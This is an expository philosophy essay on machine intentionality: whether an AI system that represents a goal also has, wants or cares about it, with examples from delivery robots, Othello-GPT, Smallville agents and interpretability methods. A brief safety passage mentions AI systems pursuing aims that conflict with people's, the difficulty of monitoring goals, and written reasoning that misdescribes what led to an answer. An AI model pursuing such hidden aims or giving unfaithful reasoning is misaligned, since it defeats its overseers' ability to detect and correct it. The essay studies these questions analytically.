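# Whether representing a goal is the same as having it: machine intentionality and care

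## Representing a goal, wanting it and caring about it

A system represents a goal when something inside it stands for an outcome that someone or something is trying to bring about. It has the goal when its own behaviour works toward that outcome. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what else a machine needs to have the goal, and about what it would need to want the outcome or care about it. Some hold that the representation only has to play the right role inside the machine. Others hold that the machine must show a certain pattern of behaviour, have motivation or reward, or be a creature with something at stake.

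People often represent goals they do not have. A chess player works out that her opponent plans to bring the queen to h7 and give mate. She may represent that plan in more detail than her opponent does, but she spends the next six moves trying to stop it. A detective infers from a receipt for glass cutters and a sketch of a museum basement that a thief is after a particular painting, and he may leave the basement door unlocked to trap the thief. A novelist writes about a miser who schemes to get his sister's house. She may understand the miser's greed better than any desire of her own, but she does not want the house.

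A goal that someone merely represents can still affect what they do, so having an effect on action can't be what distinguishes a goal they have. The chess player's representation of the plan controls nearly every move she makes, though the plan's goal is not hers. Promoting an outcome is not enough to distinguish it either. The detective promotes the break-in for a while, but he wants it at most as a means to an arrest, and he is working to prevent the thief's actual goal, which is to own the painting. The novelist differs from both because she only imagines that someone is after the house, without believing it or trying to stop him.

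### Content and attitude

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, to represent them or to stand for them. An intention, such as a plan to finish an article by Friday, is only one kind of mental state with intentionality. Beliefs, fears and hopes have it too, as do some things outside minds. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, lists the lines on a street map and the needle of a car's fuel gauge alongside a belief about the weather in South Bend. The name "Zeus" also counts, because it purports to be about someone, even though Zeus does not exist. This matters for goals because the outcome a goal is about usually does not exist yet.

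A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can get it right or wrong. It is hard to explain how such a state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a frog with a neural state that is normally caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and it could never be mistaken. Naturalistic theories therefore tend to say that the state is about whatever its function is to respond to, and that evolution, learning or a designer determines that function.

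Beliefs and desires also have a content and an attitude, which can vary separately. In the encyclopedia's example, Ava believes that the politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. The content is that Jospin is a Socialist, and the attitude is belief. She could instead have hoped it, feared it or merely wondered about it. Speaks points out that explaining her state therefore requires explaining both what makes it a belief and what gives it that content.

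This explains the opening cases. The chess player believes that her opponent wants the queen on h7, so her attitude is belief and the opponent's goal is part of its content. The detective likewise has a belief about the thief's goal, while the novelist imagines the miser's. None of them wants the outcome that the chess opponent, the thief or the miser is after, so a mind can represent a goal in full detail without having it.

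### The delivery robot and direction of fit

Three delivery robots, each working one floor of an apartment building, might all have the line "package at door 12" in memory. A technician who read out their memories would find the same four words in each, but the robots use the line differently. The logging robot uses it as a record that its camera picked up a package there, and passes this on to residents who ask. The delivering robot uses it as an order. It compares the line with what its camera shows and keeps fetching and driving until the two match. The yielding robot uses it as a note about another machine's order, so that it can stay out of that machine's way.

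The record and the order differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts her example. A shopper carries a list, and a detective following the shopper writes a list of what goes into the basket. If either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper corrects the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) draws the same contrast by comparing a belief to a statement, which is true if the world conforms to it, and a desire to a command, which someone fulfils by changing the world.

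Michael Smith turned the metaphor into something close to a test. *A State of Besire* (2021) summarises his proposal as saying that a belief tends to go out of existence when its owner perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist. If the robots find an empty doormat at door 12, the logging robot deletes its line, while the delivering robot keeps its line and goes to look for the package. The yielding robot also keeps its line, even though it is not trying to get anything to door 12, because the line is short for "the other machine has orders to put a package there", which an empty doormat does not contradict. If the other machine's order is cancelled, the yielding robot deletes the line. Its line was therefore a record all along, and the goal was part of what it recorded. The test works only for someone who knows the line's full content, which the four words do not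 reveal.

If the logging robot's camera link breaks, its record will survive any number of empty doormats, but the robot will not have started to want a package. One can reply that the record ought to have changed, and some philosophers define direction of fit by what ought to match what, instead of by what tends to happen. That definition needs a standard for what ought to happen inside a robot, and that standard most likely comes from the people who built it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little sign that philosophers will soon agree on what the metaphor literally means. The rough version is good enough for telling orders from records in a machine that is working properly.

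### From having a goal to caring

The delivering robot has a goal, if a goal is just an outcome toward which a system steers, but it may not have a desire. In *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?* (Big Questions Online, 2014), the philosopher Bennett Helm says that heat-seeking missiles and chess computers have goals but not desires. For Helm, desiring something involves finding it worth pursuing, and so caring about it. To care about something is to be emotionally affected by what happens to it: afraid when it is threatened, relieved when the threat passes, and disappointed or angry when it is harmed. Dogs and cats can care in this way, unlike missiles.

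Helm's standard is demanding. Theories of desire differ over whether wanting consists in motivation, reward or feeling, and the most widely held kind requires only a disposition to act. The missile example therefore settles less than it seems to, and distinguishing desire from caring helps. Desire is wanting an outcome, while caring is a lasting attachment to something whose fortunes matter to the one who cares. Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, ties caring to vulnerability, because a person who cares about something stands to lose when it suffers and to gain when it does well. May (2024), in *Care and vulnerability*, gives caring two marks, importance to the person and a sense of loss when its object is in danger, but seriously considers whether someone could care without the sense of loss.

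If the package falls down the lift shaft, the delivery robot marks the order as failed and takes the next one. A human courier who wanted to finish the round is annoyed for a while. A courier who knows that the package holds a neighbour's heart medicine, and who cares about the neighbour, rings the pharmacy, worries all afternoon and knocks on the door the next day to check. All three had the same goal. An engineer could program the robot to do some of what the caring courier does, such as trying again or sending an alert, but it is disputed how much of this, if any, would amount to caring.

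Programmers can give the name GOAL to the memory slot that holds the robot's line, but the name does not settle whether the robot has that goal. McDermott (1976) complained about this habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question". He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented understanding. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell has since listed such naming among the field's fallacies, as *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

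### Aboutness is one question and wanting is another

Disputes about machine minds often conflate two questions that are easy to separate in the robot's case. One is whether the robot's line is about anything (the aboutness question), and the other is whether the robot wants what the line is about (the wanting question).

People can sensibly doubt that the robot's line is about anything in its own right, because maps and fuel gauges get their meaning from people. A blue stripe on a map stands for a river because mapmakers and readers treat it that way. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that other intentional states, in this case people's, explain it. A system has original intentionality when no one else's intentional states explain it in this way. The intentionality of the robot's line seems derived too, since programmers chose the words and another team could have used the same string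 to mean that the battery was low. The philosopher John Searle argued that the symbols in a computer never have more than this derived kind of meaning.

Suppose Searle is wrong and the robots' internal states have original aboutness, because the robots learned the building by driving around it, the states track the doors, and errors in those states lead the robots astray in ways engineers can predict. The logging robot's states would then have original aboutness just as the delivering robot's do, yet the logging robot will sit in its dock all day and do nothing to get a package to door 12. So original aboutness doesn't settle whether a robot wants anything. The question stays open even for the delivering robot, which Helm would still say has no desire.

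A no has more force. If the delivering robot's line is about nothing, then the line cannot be a desire for a package at door 12, because it has no content for the robot to want. (A philosopher who reads desires off behaviour would not be moved, since on that view nobody has to start from the line.)

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) separate the question of whether language models represent the world from the question of whether they have beliefs and desires. They argue that the models meet the main conditions philosophers have placed on representation, but find the evidence on beliefs and desires inconclusive because these also require robust dispositions to act. A model could represent the world very well and still behave too haphazardly to count as wanting anything. Their confidence is about representation, the subject of most of the paper, and doesn't support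 the claim that language models want things.

### Language models and agents

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Given "To be or not to", it should put a high probability on "be". To compute these probabilities, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list over many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for others. This is how a model can link "it" to "the class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. The numbers that arise while it processes a particular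 text are called activations, and they are the main candidates for representations in Goldstein and Levinstein's sense.

Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining they adjust its weights to improve its predictions over what may be trillions of words. The model can then continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training they adjust it further, using sample conversations and ratings of its answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Pretraining alone gives us reason to expect that the model represents many goals. Goldstein and Levinstein make the general point that representing the world can help a model predict text. A model will predict the miser's next line better if something in it tracks what the miser wants, and the training text is full of misers, thieves and chess players. Pretraining therefore puts the model in the novelist's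 position. Whether post-training gives it any goals beyond those of its characters is a separate question.

A language agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and often to a memory. It runs in a loop in which the model writes an action, software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is reading, and the model writes the next action. Coding agents of this kind split a large task into parts, run tests and change plans that fail. A user or developer usually states the goal as a sentence in the prompt, the text they supply to the model, and that sentence resembles "package at door 12". If the same sentence appears in the prompt as a quotation to translate, a competent agent will translate it without carrying it out.

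Calling a system an agent also does not settle whether it wants anything. Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's view that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. For the system to have desires, Butlin holds, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning.

### Why the answer matters

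Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for asking whether language models have beliefs and desires, and not all of them require the same thing of a model. One is that people explain and predict one another's behaviour by working out what each person believes and wants. This method works on a machine only if the goals people ascribe to it are the ones that steer it. If the corridor is blocked, anyone who knows that the delivering robot has an order can predict that it will take a detour, but the same prediction about the logging robot would be wrong.

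Safety is another reason, since much of the worry about powerful AI is that systems might pursue aims of their own that conflict with people's. A model can write out a burglar's plan without intending to carry it out, so a monitor that treated every represented goal as a motive would raise many false alarms. But a goal in the thin sense, an outcome the system steers toward, is enough to make a system dangerous, even if, like a heat-seeking missile, it doesn't care about its target.

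Being harmed takes more than representing a goal or having one in the thin sense. On one important view, frustrating a creature's desires harms it, though Goldstein and Levinstein allow that being open to harm may also require consciousness. If the delivery robot has desires, erasing its order mid-delivery could be bad for it. If it has only a goal in the thin sense, erasing the order is like resetting a thermostat. And if a language model merely represents the miser's disappointment at losing the house, nobody is harmed, however well the model writes the scene.

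## The view that a goal is an inner representation with the right role

The chess player and her opponent both represent his queen giving mate on h7, but the representation leads him to prepare the mate and her to guard the square. Representationalism explains belief and desire by such differences in the role a representation plays. On this view, wanting an outcome is just having an inner representation of it that plays the role of a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, cite Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism about belief.

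The theory explains how a desire can cause an action, since inner states can set a body or a motor going. It also gives researchers something to look for inside a machine, which a theory based on behaviour alone does not.

### The desire box

Jerry Fodor gave the theory its best-known form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states it, a person believes that p exactly when the person stands in the belief relation to some mental representation S that means that p. Desire, hope and intention each have their own relation, so the relation determines which attitude the person has, and the meaning of S determines its content.

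Philosophers usually describe these relations as boxes. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants to drink orange juice and believes there is some inside. On Fodor's theory, she has a representation meaning "I drink orange juice" in her desire box. If the same representation were in her belief box, she would believe she was already drinking it. Each box stands for a functional role, not a place in the brain, and Fodor left it to psychology to discover exactly what the roles are.

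Fodor thought that the representations were sentences in a mental language, but the theory does not require this, and some philosophers have proposed inner maps instead. This flexibility makes the theory easier to apply to neural networks, whose activations look nothing like sentences.

Daniel Dennett raised an early objection with a story about a chess program. The designer of a rival program remarked that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Fodor replied that the theory covers only core cases, in which the attitude is an event that plays a causal role in the system's thinking. The program represents positions on the board, and it brings the queen out early because of how it processes them. It never uses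 a rule about queens, so the theory does not require it to contain one.

This reply raises a problem when applied to goals. A machine might steer reliably toward an outcome that it doesn't represent anywhere, and a representationalist has to deny that the machine wants that outcome. An engineer who searched for dangerous goals only among the machine's representations would miss this tendency.

### What a desire has to do

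Talk of a belief box and a desire box explains little until someone describes the roles the boxes stand for. In *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, Pautz complains that philosophers have written a great deal about what gives an inner sentence its meaning but very little about what makes it a belief or a desire. One suggestion, which Pautz takes from Fodor and Ernest Lepore, is that inner sentences count as beliefs and desires if they typically interact to cause actions that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. For example, Charlie the chimp pushes a stick down a hole to get termites. One of his inner sentences means that the stick will bring up termites, another means that he gets termites, and together they cause him to push the stick. The role can't require much more than this, because otherwise chimps would have no desires.

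The delivery robot from the last section illustrates this role. Its order, "package at door 12", moves the wheels only in combination with the robot's beliefs, such as a map that puts door 12 at the end of the corridor. If an engineer changes the map, the same order sends the robot somewhere else. Together, the order and the map produce the means to the goal, such as fetching the package and driving down the corridor. When the corridor is blocked, the robot changes its route but keeps the order.

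A desire also has to yield to stronger ones. Suppose the robot has a standing order to keep its battery above 10 percent. When the charge runs low, the robot postpones the delivery but keeps the delivery order in memory, and it resumes the delivery after recharging. Finally, the delivery order has to stop producing action once the robot has fulfilled it. A robot that kept bringing packages to door 12 after the right one had arrived would be running a routine, or pursuing some goal other than the one in its memory.

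The yielding robot's line fails this test even though it affects where that robot drives. It has this effect only in combination with the robot's own order to keep out of the other machine's way, which is how a belief works. Likewise, the chess player's representation of the mate affects her moves only because she wants to avoid losing.

Pautz thinks that even a well-specified role gives the wrong answer in some cases. If a dog bites your leg and you pull away, you want the pain to stop and believe that pulling away will stop it. But you would make the same movement if you wanted the pain to get worse and believed that pulling away would make it worse. Nobody accepts the second explanation, but on Fodor's theory something like it could briefly become true.

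Pautz imagines a hungry early human without language who gets cheese for pressing a button when two chips differ in colour, and a shock for pressing it when they match. After several trials the subject sees a red chip and a green chip and presses the button as before. This time a malfunction has put "the colours are the same" into the belief box, along with "pressing when they are the same brings cheese". The two errors cancel out, and the subject's experience and dispositions have not changed, but the theory implies that the subject now believes red and green to be the same colour. Pautz finds this plainly false. Stricter conditions on the boxes would imply that the subject had lost the belief about the colours altogether, which Pautz thinks is no better. Pautz concludes that beliefs and desires depend on experience and dispositions to act, whatever sentences are in the boxes.

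A representationalist could accept the odd result, and the robots make this easier. Suppose that one robot's order is "no package at door 12" and that its map wrongly implies that taking a package there will clear the doormat. It will set off down the corridor just as a robot with the normal order and a correct map would. But when each robot arrives and its camera shows a package on the mat, the normal robot has carried out its order and the other has not. In Pautz's case the difference stays hidden because Pautz stipulates that it would not show under any circumstances. In a machine that checks its results, the difference usually would show, and an engineer would want to know about it beforehand.

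### The evidence that language models represent things

We can ask which box a language model's representations are in only if it has representations. Goldstein and Levinstein use five conditions to argue that language models do. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players put black and white discs on a board of sixty-four squares and turn over each other's discs. The researchers trained the model only on lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, without the rules or any picture of the board, and it learned to continue games with legal moves.

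A representation must carry information. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that p if, given suitable background conditions, p is certain when the state occurs. Others require only that the state make p more likely. Li's team looked for such information by training probes, small classifiers that guess from the model's activations whether each square on the Othello board is black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

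This result alone does not show that the model uses the information. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that. So a representation must also affect what the system does. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different colour on a chosen square, the model's predictions shifted toward moves that would be legal on the altered board, which shows that the information was in a form the model used.

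Fodor also required that the effects resemble ordinary reasoning. Othello-GPT meets this requirement fairly well. It can predict legal moves on boards that no legal game could reach. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all games with one of those openings out of the training data, the model handled those games as well as the others. But later work suggests that it derives its moves from the board using thousands of separate rules of thumb instead of a few principles. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that this may make its behaviour less like a psychology.

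On some theories, representations must also mirror the structure of what they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Millière and Buckner report that the geometry of Othello-GPT's activations corresponds to the layout of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is colour. After seeing names paired with numerical colour codes only for reds, the text-only model GPT-3 could also match names to codes for blues, which suggests that it had already learned how the colours relate to one another.

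The fifth condition, selection, requires that a state arose through a process that favoured it for what it tracks. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process because it keeps the weights that reduce error.

Together, these findings are good evidence of representation, at least in Othello-GPT. Some of the conditions come in degrees, and Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a robotic vacuum cleaner may satisfy a few of them a little. But nearly all the evidence is about representing how things are, such as where the discs lie or how blue relates to red, and that is far from having a goal. Li's team trained Othello-GPT to continue games, for example, and Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it plays out possible futures in search of a win. If a probe found "black is about to win" in its activations, that representation would be a record, like the logging robot's.

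One result in Goldstein and Levinstein's survey describes something closer to a goal. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, features for the rhyming word become active before the model writes the line that will end with it. These features represent a word the model hasn't written yet, and the words that follow lead up to it. This is part of a desire's role, although the state may last for only one line.

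Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have desires, mainly because their behaviour is unstable. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, and a representation that steers behaviour under one wording but not another may not count as a desire. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that the agent in a chess session wants to beat you and has no interest in the poetry that another session is writing. The other is that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour.

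The second reply needs independent support, because almost anything a chatbot writes could be an attempt to please someone. A representationalist can look for that support in the model's activations, all of which researchers can inspect if they have the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore expect the question to be easier to settle on this theory than on one that relies on behaviour.

### Goals written in English

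Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some machines already meet Fodor's conditions, and that we can see this without a probe. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a language agent with a written backstory that includes its occupation, relationships and goals. The program adds what the agent observes to a file of English sentences called a memory stream. It uses a language model to score memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for each day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

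One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check the agent against three conditions that Fodor set for a psychology of beliefs and desires. First, the states must have content that the world can match or fail to match, as English sentences do. Second, they must have causal powers, and the sentence about the party changed what the agent did. Third, common-sense generalisations about belief and desire must be largely true of them, as they seem to be of an agent that invites people to a party because it wants to hold one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents have a language of thought and that it is English.

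The agents also take their goals into account when deciding whether to attend to something new, and some philosophers consider this kind of influence on attention a feature of desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recognise that one kind of representationalist could deny that the agents have desires, namely one who defines the role of desire by the scientific details of human cognition, which the agents do not share. That definition would also exclude any alien whose brain worked differently from ours.

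A harder question is whether the party sentence works as a desire or only as an instruction. A slip of paper with an address on it can direct a courier without being the courier's desire. The slip has content, it affects where the courier goes, and anyone who reads it can predict the route. But it has this effect only because the courier already wants to do the job, so it would have no effect on a courier who had just resigned.

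The wording of the file strengthens this worry. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for an agent's desire that p is a sentence in its memory stream of the form "You desire that p", and that the best candidate for its belief that p is a sentence in the same stream whose content is p. In Fodor's picture, the same sentence would be a belief in one box and a desire in another. The memory stream is instead a single box that holds a different sentence for each, and taken literally, "You desire that there be a party" expresses the agent's belief about itself. People can have such a belief without having the desire. A student may be convinced that she wants to be a doctor and find, on the first day of medical school, that she never did.

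The program does some of the sorting by passing the agent's goals to the planning step each day. The language model does the rest. Given a sentence about what the agent desires, it writes the plan of someone who desires it. It also ranks the party against the agent's other aims, and stops planning the party once the memory stream records that it took place. So the sentence alone does not play the role of a desire, but the sentence together with the model's tendency to act on such sentences may, if anything does.

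Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept this. They compare the language model to the agent's cerebral cortex, and a representation in a human brain would also do nothing without the rest of the brain. On their view the agent is the whole system, and the courier is a poor comparison because he has wants of his own apart from the slip. This reply is fair, but it makes the claim depend on how the whole system behaves when its text changes. An experimenter could have a passing resident tell the agent to forget about parties, or could move the party sentence from the backstory to a list of other people's wishes. If the agent drops the party as soon as a stranger tells it to, the sentence was working as an instruction that anyone could cancel. The case for a desire is much stronger if the agent keeps planning, changes the venue when the café closes and gives up only for something it ranks higher.

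Goldstein co-wrote both papers, and the one with Levinstein is more cautious about agents than the one with Kirk-Giannini. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that beliefs and desires would naturally explain how coding agents pursue long plans, but they count it against these agents that users set their goals and that the agents often start each session with no memory of the last. The lack of memory is easier to fix, since a developer can give an agent a lasting file, as Park's team did.

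### Reading goals out of a network

If the file only prompts the language model, a representationalist will want to know what happens inside the model after it reads the file. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research programme for answering such questions. Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI system's behaviour by its inner workings, and much of their work identifies concepts in the system. Chalmers argues that they also need to identify whole propositions, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They must also identify the attitude that the system takes toward the proposition.

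Chalmers aims for a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In a very simple example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Such a log would distinguish the two players from the start of this section. A list of active concepts might read "queen, h7, mate" for both, but his thought log would list the mate as a goal, while hers would list a judgment about what he is trying to do.

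Existing methods fall short of this, especially for goals. Researchers use causal tracing to locate the activations that matter most when a model completes a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They can then edit the model to answer "Rome", and it will then advise tourists to fly to Rome. The edit changes something like a belief. Chalmers suggests that researchers might extend the method to sentences beginning "My goal is that", but a model can also complete such a sentence for a character in a story.

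Probes have a different problem, because training them requires labelled examples. For "there is a black disc on e4", researchers can label each example by looking at the board. For "wants p", they would need examples in which the model wants p and others in which it only represents p, and nobody has agreed on how to tell these apart. Researchers could prompt the model to pursue p in one set of texts and to describe someone else pursuing p in another, but the probe might then learn to recognise the kind of prompt.

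Sparse auto-encoders don't require researchers to choose a target in advance. They are networks that break a model's activations into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. One study found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when the researchers turned it up, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. This doesn't show that the model had a desire, since a person with a song stuck in their head also keeps returning to it without wanting to. Chalmers notes that if turning up a feature makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, this is some evidence that the feature represents cats. But the difference between talking about cats and seeking them out matters a great deal when the question is whether the system wants them.

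A model's written reasoning can state goals outright, but it is not a reliable thought log because it often misdescribes what led to the answer and leaves things out.

Better tools would not fully remove the difficulty. Chalmers divides the principles for working out what a state represents into principles of information, which concern what the state correlates with, and principles of use, which concern what it brings about. Principles of information suit perception and probes. But a desire for something that hasn't happened cannot correlate with its happening, so researchers have to rely mostly on use. The classic principle of use is, roughly, that a system desires p when it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true. Researchers therefore have to infer a system's beliefs to infer its desires, and, as the dog bite showed, different pairs of beliefs and desires can explain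 the same act. They would have to change the supposed goal while holding the beliefs fixed, and see whether the system found new means to the new outcome.

For Chalmers, a system can have a goal without having a mind. A thermostat may not have desires in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70. Chalmers calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes". Engineers can therefore log a system's goals without first settling whether machines think, and that may be all they need to predict its behaviour. But a log full of goals would not show that the system wants anything in the sense in which Mary wants orange juice. Chalmers treats that as a further question, and suspects that the dispute over it is partly about words.

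### Unity of purpose

A thought log might contain many goals that each have the right effects but do not fit together. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that theories of agency based on inner representations usually overlook this. Shea calls a system outcome-directed if its behaviour fits the pattern of bringing about a result, whatever is inside the system, and goal-directed if real inner representations of goals produce the behaviour.

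Ascribing goals on the basis of behaviour requires some coherence among them, because a system that keeps undoing its own work shows no pattern for the goals to explain. Realists about representation, who hold that goals are real inner states, can identify each state separately, so their theory allows a system to have many goals that defeat one another.

Shea gives the example of a person who wants both food and social status, and who avoids gorging at a buffet because friends would think less of them. Suppose a guest takes a third helping in front of everyone, gaining one unit of food and losing three units of status. Later the guest gives a full plate away, losing two units of food and regaining one unit of status. The guest now has one unit less food and two units less status than if they had done neither. The first choice makes sense only if the guest values a unit of food at more than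 three units of status, and the second only if they value it at less than half a unit, so no single weighting supports both.

At each moment, the guest's desires seemed to meet every requirement of the role. They combined with beliefs to produce means of satisfying them, and stronger desires prevailed over weaker ones. But their strengths changed from one choice to the next for no reason. Shea concludes that an account of agency should include mechanisms that keep such trade-offs fairly stable. Shea treats this stability as a matter of degree, since people are often inconsistent, and the danger of instability grows as a system gains more sophisticated ways of pursuing goals.

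A representationalist could agree about agency and still deny that wanting requires unity. On this view, the guest at the buffet wants food and wants to be well liked, but manages the two desires badly. This seems right for people, who show what they want in many other ways. It is less convincing for language agents, where a goal's effect on behaviour may be the main evidence that the agent has it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's prompt all shape an agent's behaviour at once, with no clear ranking among them.

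Suppose an agent running a shop has "increase sales" and "protect the profit on each item" in its goals file. It cuts prices on Monday after reading a sales report, raises them on Tuesday after reading a profit report, and loses customers both times. An engineer could find that both goals are represented inside the agent and that each affects what it does, but still couldn't predict Wednesday's prices without knowing which report the agent would read.

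## The view that a goal is a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists would conclude that the shop agent has neither of the two goals in any settled way. On their view, a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it, together with suitable beliefs, best explains what it does. Its internal states matter only because they produce its behaviour.

### The intentional stance

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises the best-known form of this view, which is Daniel Dennett's. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics, for example to work out where a sliding rock will stop. From the design stance, one assumes that a thing will do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with their computers. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what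 it ought to want and what it ought to believe given what it could observe, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

All three stances work on the delivery robot. A physicist could calculate its path from the current in its motors and the friction of the carpet. Someone who has read the manual can say that it will return to its dock when the battery runs low. A resident who knows none of this can still predict that it will take the service lift, because it has a package for door 12 and has just seen that the corridor is blocked.

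The intentional stance is useless for the rock, since saying that it wants to reach the bottom of the hill predicts nothing that gravity doesn't. Dennett excludes such cases by defining an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, think that people ascribe mental states to one another because it saves them from having to understand the underlying mechanisms, and ask when it would be reasonable to do the same for a language model.

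Donald Davidson came to a related view by thinking about language. Suppose a stranger says "gleb" whenever it starts to rain. A listener can take the word to mean rain only by assuming that the stranger believes it is raining, so the listener has to work out the stranger's meanings and beliefs together. This requires what Davidson called charity, the assumption that the stranger is right about most things. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, report that Davidson considered charity more than a handy rule and thought error is possible only against a background of widespread success. It follows that nobody could have just one belief. Davidson also held that only creatures with language have beliefs, so on his view the delivery robot has none, though Dennett would say it has some.

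Robert Stalnaker came closest to a definition. He proposed that desiring p consists in a disposition to do things that would tend to make p happen, provided that one's beliefs are correct. Believing p consists in a disposition to do things that would tend to get one what one wants, provided that p is the case and one's other beliefs are correct too. A desire for orange juice and a belief that there is some in the refrigerator account for Mary's walk there only when combined. Because desire and belief are defined in terms of each other, an interpreter has to look for a whole set of beliefs and desires that fits everything Mary is disposed to do. More than one set may fit, as with the dog bite.

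### Goals without an inner representation of them

If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, a system can have one without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a possible case from neuroscience. Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found that cells in the brains of mice encode how far the animals have got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice don't need to represent the goal to reach it. The mice use the same structure to reach several different outcomes, so a state that means "halfway" needn't be about any one of them, though a representationalist could object that "halfway to the water" already mentions the water.

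The view also implies that a system can represent a goal, and even plan for it, without having it. Suppose a botched repair disconnects the delivery robot's planning program from its wheels. The program still holds the order for door 12 and keeps planning routes there, but the wheels follow an old test routine that drives the robot in circles around the lobby. A representationalist may say the robot wants to deliver the package but can't, like a paralysed person. An interpretationist watching the robot doesn't need to attribute that desire to it, because the test routine is enough to predict its every movement.

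Interpretationists can still say that paralysed people want things. A paralysed person may blink answers to questions, and would reach for a glass if the paralysis lifted. But the robot would also set off for door 12 if someone reconnected its wheels. So interpretationists have to decide how much weight to give to what a system would do in other circumstances. If they give it too little, their view implies that some paralysed people have no desires, but if they give it a great deal, the planning program becomes important again, since it explains why the reconnected robot would go to door 12.

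### Measuring the pattern

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. The system's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

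$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the system has when making it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Π_U is a set of imaginary agents that pursue U with every degree of competence, from perfect to hopeless, and are otherwise as random as possible. The first logarithm measures how well one of these agents predicts the real choice, and the second measures how well a random guess does. The formula averages the difference over the system's actual behaviour and takes the result for the agent that predicts best.

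A mouse with one choice to make smells cheese on its left or its right, each equally likely, and goes toward it 90% of the time. A random guess gives each direction a probability of ½, and log₂ ½ is −1. The best of the imaginary agents also goes toward the cheese 90% of the time, so the average log probability it gives the mouse's choice is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.47 − (−1), or about 0.53 bits. An imaginary agent that goes toward the cheese 99% of the time would predict this mouse less well, with a gain of only 0.32 bits over the random guess, because it gives a wrong turn a probability of only 1%. A mouse that picks a side at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 1.

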